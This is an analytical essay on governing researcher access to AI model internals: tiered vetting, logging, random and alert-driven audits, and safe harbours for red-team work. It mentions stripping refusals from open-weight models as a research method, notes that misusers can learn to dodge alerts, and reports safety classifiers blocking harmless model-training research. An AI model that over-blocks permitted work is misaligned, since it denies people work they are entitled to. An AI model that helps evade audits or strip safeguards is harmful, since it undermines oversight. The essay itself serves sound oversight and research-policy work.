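Researchers without a private arrangement had more trouble in mid-2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with classifiers that flagged prompts involving dangerous biology, hacking or attempts to develop frontier models. According to The Batch's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, most independent testers used the programming interface, where flagged prompts got no answer. Testers could count these as failures or have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. They couldn't test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had not released publicly. Some safety researchers also complained that the classifiers blocked harmless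 work on training small models, although others did similar work without trouble.

The Batch objects that a score without the classifiers would describe a model the public can't use. That matters to a company choosing a product, but someone estimating the danger needs the score without the classifiers.

Anthropic had also announced that, in a narrow set of cases, it would limit Fable 5's help with frontier model development without telling the user. Its methods included rewriting prompts and steering the model's activations. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic dropped the secrecy within 48 hours, after strong protests, and that users could then see whenever the weaker model took over. Mowshowitz still considers it legitimate for Anthropic to stop others from using its models to build rival ones. But at a provider of model internals, hidden steering would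 be worse than a ban, because researchers who don't know that the provider is changing the activations may publish false results.

Both companies have since expanded their trusted-access tiers, but these don't solve this problem because they cover security work. The Batch's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI also planned to reserve its riskiest biology and chemistry capabilities for vetted organisations. Neither company appears to have a similar programme for research on AI itself.

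### A scheme with four tiers

An internals provider could combine these ideas as follows. The "listed subjects" are the same few that would trigger a review under screening.

| Tier | Evidence | Models and powers | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | A confirmed email address | Any experiment on smaller open-weight models | Open interface |
| Registered | Photo ID and an institution or sponsor | Very large open-weight models; closed models if only summaries come back | Open interface with a cap on outgoing data |
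| Project | As above, plus a security key and an approved project | Closed models: activations, gradients, fine-tuning and samples of text | Supervised interface |
| Secure site | As above, plus a named team, background checks and a signed agreement | Unreleased models; full answers on listed subjects | Guarded room or locked-down machine |

The open tier needs no identity check because anyone can download the models and run the same experiments themselves. Users must register when the provider supplies something scarce, such as free hardware for a very large model or any access to a closed one. The secure site is for the rare cases in which the model's answers are themselves dangerous. Anthropic, for example, judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons.

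Providers can ask for a user's identity, affiliation and purpose, each for a different reason. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, according to Wybitul. It deters people who don't want their name on record and makes it harder for someone the provider has banned to return under a new email address. An affiliation gives the provider someone else to contact. Neither shows what a person intends to do, so the provider should also ask for the purpose in a form it can test: the model, the research question, the results the study needs, and why the tier below isn't enough.

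Suppose Wanjiru, a master's student in Nairobi, wants to know whether a probe can still detect harmful answers after a model has lost its refusals. She begins in the open tier and removes the refusals from gpt-oss-20B without asking anyone. To try a closed model, she registers with her passport, and her supervisor sponsors her. She can now measure how often the closed model refuses before and after the edit, but she can't read its answers. The probe needs activations, so she applies for the project tier and explains why a summary isn't enough. A reviewer grants her six months of access to activations at two layers of the model and to 50 sampled answers on subjects that aren't listed, and she never needs the secure site.

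A closed model should move to a less restrictive tier once an open-weight model matches it, unless its developer still wants to protect trade secrets. With a gap of about three months between closed and open-weight models, the provider would have to review its list at least every quarter.

The checks would be manageable because few people need the long ones. Suppose the service has 1,000 users, of whom 800 stay in the open tier, 170 register, 25 have projects and five work at the secure site. If vetting takes ten minutes for a registered user, three hours for a project and 20 hours for the secure site, the total is about 203 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. Giving all 1,000 users the three-hour check would take 3,000 hours.

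### People without credentials

Screening by credentials favours people who already have a post at a known institution in a favoured country. OpenAI requires individuals who use Daybreak to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't offer it in every region. In an October 2026 version of its page, Anthropic listed reasons an organisation might not get access, including the legal environment it works in and the risk that someone could compel it to share its access. A laboratory that improves its security could therefore still be refused because of its country's laws.

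In some countries, the government can order a laboratory to hand over its login. How serious this risk is depends on what the login gives access to. The risk may justify denying a team full answers about pathogens, but it hardly justifies denying the same team a result reported only as a percentage. A provider should therefore exclude teams by country only from the upper tiers of access, unless the law requires broader exclusions.

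Sponsorship helps people who have no standing of their own. A university, a research group or a non-profit would confirm who the researcher is, name a supervisor and promise to answer questions if something goes wrong. A sponsor that lied could lose the right to sponsor anyone for a year. An honest mistake should carry no penalty, or sponsors will support only people they have known for years.

Sponsorship still leaves out people who don't know anyone who could sponsor them. The provider could accept other evidence from them, as Anthropic does for small firms. This could be public code, earlier experiments in the open tier, or a conversation with a reviewer about the planned study. Wybitul likewise recommends manual approval for people who face structural barriers. Reviewing applicants this way takes more staff time per person and admits a few more impostors, which is tolerable if new users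 begin with summaries. A broad open tier helps most, because it lets unknown researchers build a record that the provider can see.

### Vetted users and stolen accounts

Vetting can't stop a qualified person from misusing their access later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. That one leak let people get the model without being vetted. Remote access limits the damage because a dishonest user can misuse their own sessions but can't share the model itself.

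A thief can also take over an honest user's account. OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak members to sign in with a hardware key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September 2026, but OpenAI's page gives 1 October. Hurel and colleagues also recommend credentials that expire automatically, because attackers can exploit old accounts that nobody watches.

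Closing accounts when projects end reduces the risk of theft. If thieves take over one account in a hundred each year, a provider with 30 accounts in the upper two tiers has a 26 per cent chance of losing at least one in a year. If each account closes with its project, after four months on average, only about ten are open at any time and the chance falls to about 10 per cent. If all 1,000 users had upper-tier powers, the provider should expect to lose ten such accounts a year. In the project tier, a thief could also use only the experiments and results that the reviewer approved for the real user.

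### Keeping decisions independent

A gatekeeper that dislikes criticism can withhold access from critics. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the approval changed anything. A better contract would give the developer a fixed number of days to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but wouldn't let it remove conclusions. The evaluator should remain free to say that the developer removed something.

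Unexplained decisions cause similar suspicion even when nobody intends harm. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. When OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from the affected individual accounts, apologised and invited people to reapply, with no guarantee of success. Some secrecy about fraud checks is reasonable, since impostors would study them. But a provider that makes a mistake should normally leave access in place while it checks again, unless it has seen signs of misuse.

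Published criteria make favouritism easier to spot. The provider could also report how many applicants it accepted and refused in each tier, by region and type of institution. These figures would be informative about the 170 registered users, but the five users at the secure site are too few for that, so written reasons and an appeal matter more there.

Bucknall and Trager suggest an independent organisation to mediate between developers and researchers and set common rules. They warn that it might break competition law, make AI research harder to enter or strengthen the leading companies. A small provider could start on a smaller scale by paying three outside researchers fixed fees to decide applications to the upper tiers. The provider could still suspend an account immediately in an emergency, but the reviewers would have to confirm the suspension within five working days.

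Outside reviewers can't protect a researcher from the model's developer if the provider needs the developer's permission to host the model. The hosting agreement should therefore let the developer withdraw the model from all users, but not bar an individual researcher unless the reviewers accept a security reason for doing so. Without such a reason, a developer could block a critic only by withdrawing the model from everyone, which would be hard to do quietly.

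## Logging experiments and auditing them afterwards

Vetting and screening happen before a provider knows what a user will do with a model. An audit examines the records of experiments that have already run, so honest researchers don't have to wait for permission. But it comes too late to stop an experiment, and it can cover only what the provider recorded.

### What the log has to contain

An auditor needs six things to judge an experiment afterwards:

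- the user's account and, if there is one, the approved project
- the exact version of the model and any system prompt
- the changes the user requested, such as which activations to overwrite or which examples to train on
- the prompts
- the model's outputs
- the data the user took away

An incomplete log can be nearly useless. If it records changes to the model but not the prompts, an auditor can see that someone removed the model's refusals but not whether they then asked it harmless questions or how to make nerve gas. The model's outputs and the data the user downloads need separate entries, because a model may write 2,000 harmful answers on the server while the user receives only a summary percentage.

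NDIF's server already receives each experiment as a list of operations and, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, stores the results for the user to collect. A provider could keep a copy of both. The page where users register for an NDIF key has no terms on logging or audits, so new users can't tell from it what NDIF keeps.

Activations take up far more space than text. A model with 100 stages that computes 10,000 two-byte numbers at each stage produces 2 megabytes of activations for every token, or 2 gigabytes for a text of 1,000 tokens. Saving the request and the random seed, which is the number that fixes the model's random choices, takes far less space, and the provider can rerun the experiment if an auditor needs the activations. The rerun may differ slightly on other hardware, but rarely enough to matter to an auditor.

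A provider can't log experiments on a model after a user downloads it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning is less risky than publishing weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. But the company can't monitor or revoke the fine-tuned open models that its customers download. Little is lost if the original weights were already public, but a provider of closed models would lose most of the value of its audits by allowing such downloads.

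### How long to keep the log, and who may read it

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, even for organisations that had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, 30 days is a minimum, and the company keeps data longer for safety investigations or if the law requires it.

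Thirty days of records are enough to look for patterns in recent use but not to investigate complaints about research, which may not arrive until a paper comes out a year later. Keeping everything for years would expose more data to theft and court orders. A provider could keep the full record for 90 days and an outline for two years. The outline would contain the user, date, model, type of change and amount of data taken, plus a fingerprint of the request, which is a short string computed from its contents that changes if they are altered. If a complaint arrived in the eighteenth month, the researcher could hand over the original code and the auditor could check it against the fingerprint. This doesn't work if the researcher has lost the code or won't supply it, so the provider should keep full records longer for its riskiest models.

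By default, no one at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged something, and a tamper-proof log records each access. An internals provider could copy most of this. It would need another rule for random audits, since those involve reading sessions that nothing has flagged, and it should tell users about the audits before they sign up.

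### Random audits, alerts and complaints

A provider can choose sessions to audit at random, in response to an automated alert, or after a complaint. No provider seems to have published a comparison of how well these methods work, but the hypothetical provider from the screening calculation allows a rough one. It has 10,000 sessions a month, 10 of them malicious, and each review takes half an hour. Suppose auditors recognise misuse in 80% of the malicious sessions they review.

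| Sessions audited | Number read | Hours | Misuse found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random quarter of all sessions | 2,500 | 1,250 | 2.0 |
| A random quarter of the 1,000 riskiest sessions | 250 | 125 | 1.6 |
| Every session that raised an alert | 209 | 105 | 7.2 |

Reviewing alerts finds far more misuse per hour than random audits do, although most alerts are false alarms. But alerts detect only what their designers anticipated, and attackers can avoid them by working out what sets them off, which they can't do with random audits. Auditing a random quarter of all experiments would take about eight people working full time, so it makes sense to concentrate random audits on closed models and experiments that return text on dangerous subjects.

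Random audits can also give a rough estimate of how common misuse is. If auditors read 300 random sessions and find no misuse, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all sessions involve misuse, assuming they miss nothing. They would need about 3,000 sessions with no misuse to lower that bound to 0.1 per cent, the rate in this example.

Complaints come from people who know something the log doesn't contain, such as a victim or a colleague who saw what a researcher did with the answers. But complaints are slow and depend on someone noticing a problem. A rival could also complain to learn about unpublished work, so the auditor should tell the complainant only whether the provider took action.

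### The chance of catching a misuser

As an illustration, suppose a provider audits a random quarter of all sessions, the most that the 2026 pathogen policy allows for its random audits. The chance that a user's *n* misuse sessions all escape selection is 0.75ⁿ, so the chance that auditors sample at least one is 1 − 0.75ⁿ. If auditors recognise misuse in four out of five of the misuse sessions they sample, the chance of discovering each session falls from 25 to 20 per cent, and the chance of discovering at least one is 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

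| Misuse sessions | At least one sampled | At least one sampled and recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 5 | 76 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 10 | 94 per cent | 89 per cent |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that auditors have an independent chance of recognising misuse in each session they audit. A user who disguises every session in the same way may fool them every time. If a fifth of misusers have a disguise that always works, and auditors always recognise the others, the chance of catching a misuser who runs ten sessions falls from 89 per cent to 75.

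Sampling sessions is better than sampling users for finding repeated misuse, unless each session looks innocent on its own. If the provider picked a quarter of its users and read everything they did, someone with ten misuse sessions would have only a 25 per cent chance of selection, whereas a random quarter of all sessions would probably include at least one of the ten. A reasonable compromise is to sample sessions and read more of a user's work when one looks odd.

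The speed of the audit determines how much harm it prevents. If auditors read sampled sessions the same day and the provider closes the account as soon as they find misuse, a persistent misuser completes five sessions on average, including the one that auditors catch. If auditors start work at the end of the month, the same person can finish all ten sessions in an afternoon. The audit can then prevent harm only if the risk of being caught deters the person from starting.

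Audits deter users whose identity the provider has checked much more than anonymous users, who have less to lose. A doctoral student with a named supervisor and a thesis that relies on the service would probably find even a 20 per cent risk of being caught alarming. A user who registered under a false name with a free email address would lose very little, because they could just open another account.

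Someone who needs only one dangerous answer has an 80 per cent chance of escaping discovery. Reading every session would cut that chance only to 20 per cent and would take about 5,000 hours a month. More importantly, the user already has the answer by the time an audit finds it. The audit may still let the provider warn the police or close the gap that the user exploited. But if a single answer could cause a catastrophe, the provider has to check it before releasing it.

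### What happens after a finding

Auditors should respond to most findings by first asking the researcher for an explanation. Suppose an alert flags a postdoctoral researcher who sent 3,180 harmful requests in one night to a model without refusals. When the auditor asks why, she says she was running a public benchmark of 159 requests once for each of 20 layers. The auditor compares her prompts with the benchmark, finds that they match and closes the case the same day. If the provider had suspended her before asking, it would have stopped her work for no reason.

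If the researcher's answer is unconvincing, the provider could withdraw only the access involved, such as the ability to receive text from a closed model. If the provider sees a risk of serious harm, it should suspend the whole account immediately. The suspension should be subject to the same outside confirmation and right of appeal as other access decisions, and the researcher should be able to see the relevant records.

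Reports to other organisations are harder to undo than a suspension. If the provider mistakenly reports a researcher to their university, the model's developer or other providers, the report could harm the researcher for years. Except in an emergency, the provider should wait until the appeal is over before reporting anyone. It should also tell the researcher what it reported and to whom, unless this would obstruct a criminal investigation.

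Actual terms of service give the provider more freedom than this. Thinking Machines reserves the "right (but not the obligation)" to monitor customers' use and content, by software or by hand. It can suspend an account immediately if it reasonably determines that the use poses a security risk, could create legal liability or breaks its rules. Those rules prohibit anything it considers harmful or objectionable. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and to restore access once the problem is resolved.

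The terms provide no internal appeal. Disputes go to confidential arbitration in San Francisco, so other users can't learn from the outcome. In most cases the company's liability is limited to the greater of $100 or the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, so a student using free credits could rarely recover more than $100 for a wrongful suspension.

For ordinary use of AI models, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 bans in the first half of 2025. These totals don't measure dangerous use, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaching its commercial terms or its rules on supported regions.

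About 11 per cent of the appeals in 2026 succeeded, but successful appeals amounted to 0.4 per cent of bans. The share of bans that were mistaken is probably above 0.4 per cent, because some wrongly banned people never appeal, and below 11 per cent, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Anthropic (2026) has also published case studies of people who misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, with estimates of how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of the harm.

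NDIF, Goodfire and Thinking Machines seem to have published no audits or enforcement figures for access to model internals. A provider could start by reporting how many sessions it audited at random, how many after alerts and how many after complaints. It could also report how often it found misuse and how many suspensions it reversed.

### Safe harbours for good-faith research

Researchers who test safeguards may worry that an auditor will mistake their work for an attack. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes researchers who fear losing their accounts or their chance of a job at the company they criticise. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged their work.

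A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people for research done in good faith. HackerOne, which runs programmes through which organisations invite outsiders to report security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour text for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the text builds partly on a policy the US Justice Department announced in 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law.

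An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises to exempt good-faith research from any terms of service that would restrict it. It also promises not to sue or report the researchers, even if they bypass technical protections, and to take steps to make their good faith known if someone else sues them. To qualify, the research must aim to test, investigate or correct a flaw, avoid harm to people, and mainly serve the safety of the system or its users. Demanding payment before disclosing a finding, or copying a model to build a competing product, may not qualify.

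HackerOne adds that the organisation shouldn't decide alone whether someone acted in good faith and can't withdraw protection retroactively. Both rules would help after an audit, when the provider would otherwise be judging a complaint about its own service. HackerOne has an interest in promoting the text because it sells the programmes in which organisations adopt it, but any provider could write similar promises into its terms.

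An internals provider would need to change the text in two ways. The statement covers research that someone reports to the organisation, but many studies of refusals find no flaw in the provider's service, so the researchers have nothing to report. It also covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. A provider that hosts Meta's Llama can promise not to act against its users, but it can't make that promise for Meta, so it should ask developers to agree to the same protection before it hosts their models.

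Thinking Machines Lab supports this kind of research without clearly permitting it. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the lab recommends white-box access for vetted safety researchers and compares their work to crash tests. It also fine-tuned versions of its own Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. The lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for projects that include testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning meant to remove them.

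Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits removing a model's safety measures to generate forbidden content, with no stated exception for research. Someone who removes refusals and counts the harmful answers has arguably broken this rule. The policy allows the company to agree to other terms in writing, so a researcher should ask for such an agreement before starting. A grant alone may not be enough, because under the grant terms, separate conditions still govern use of the company's services. The company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* doesn't help either, because it excludes model safety issues and gives an email address for raising them.

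### Protecting unpublished ideas

A complete log also reveals what a researcher is trying to discover. The people who could read it may work on the same questions, because university teams and companies that study model internals also build the services. Even if nobody steals an idea, a researcher who suspects that a competitor can read the log may keep their best experiments off the service.

Providers' terms differ widely on keeping and using customers' content. Thinking Machines Lab keeps content from customers of its paid fine-tuning service only as long as necessary to provide the service or comply with the law, and it promises not to train its own models on that content. Its *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* (2026) cover a free service that gives no access to weights. Under those terms, prompts and outputs aren't confidential, and the company may keep them indefinitely and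 use them for training.

Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* govern a platform for understanding and changing models. Customers own the records of their work, including prompts, intermediate outputs and evaluation results, but give Goodfire a permanent licence to use them to improve and train its platform. Goodfire may not identify the customer or reveal confidential information in doing so. Its duty of confidentiality generally ends after five years, except for trade secrets.

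Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), grant proposals may become public, so ideas could be exposed before an experiment starts. Participants also need written approval to publish work that uses the company's materials or mentions the company, which could make it harder to publish an unwelcome result.

One remedy is to have auditors from outside the provider read the logs. They would sign a confidentiality agreement, declare their own research topics and step aside from any case too close to their work. They could also start with a restricted copy of the logs that shows the model, the type of change and the amount of data returned, but omits prompts and outputs. If that were enough to clear 200 of the 250 risky sessions in the example above, auditors would have to read only 50 in full.

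A provider could also seal the logs of low-risk experiments for six months, or until the paper comes out, and open them earlier only after an alert or a serious complaint. It would have to keep those logs for more than 90 days. The delay would make random audits useless for stopping misuse in progress, so the provider shouldn't offer it for closed models with dangerous abilities.

Customers can also store the logs themselves. Anthropic developed such a system with a group that includes security chiefs from large American banks. The group wanted to know who holds the data and the encryption keys, what data automated review can access, and when a person may look at it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The logs stay in the customer's cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, and Anthropic's software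 still checks them for misuse. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August 2026.

A university laboratory may not have the staff to run a logging system, and a dishonest user could delete the records. If the provider kept a fingerprint of every session, it could at least detect missing or altered records. It could then suspend access over an unexplained gap until the user restored them.
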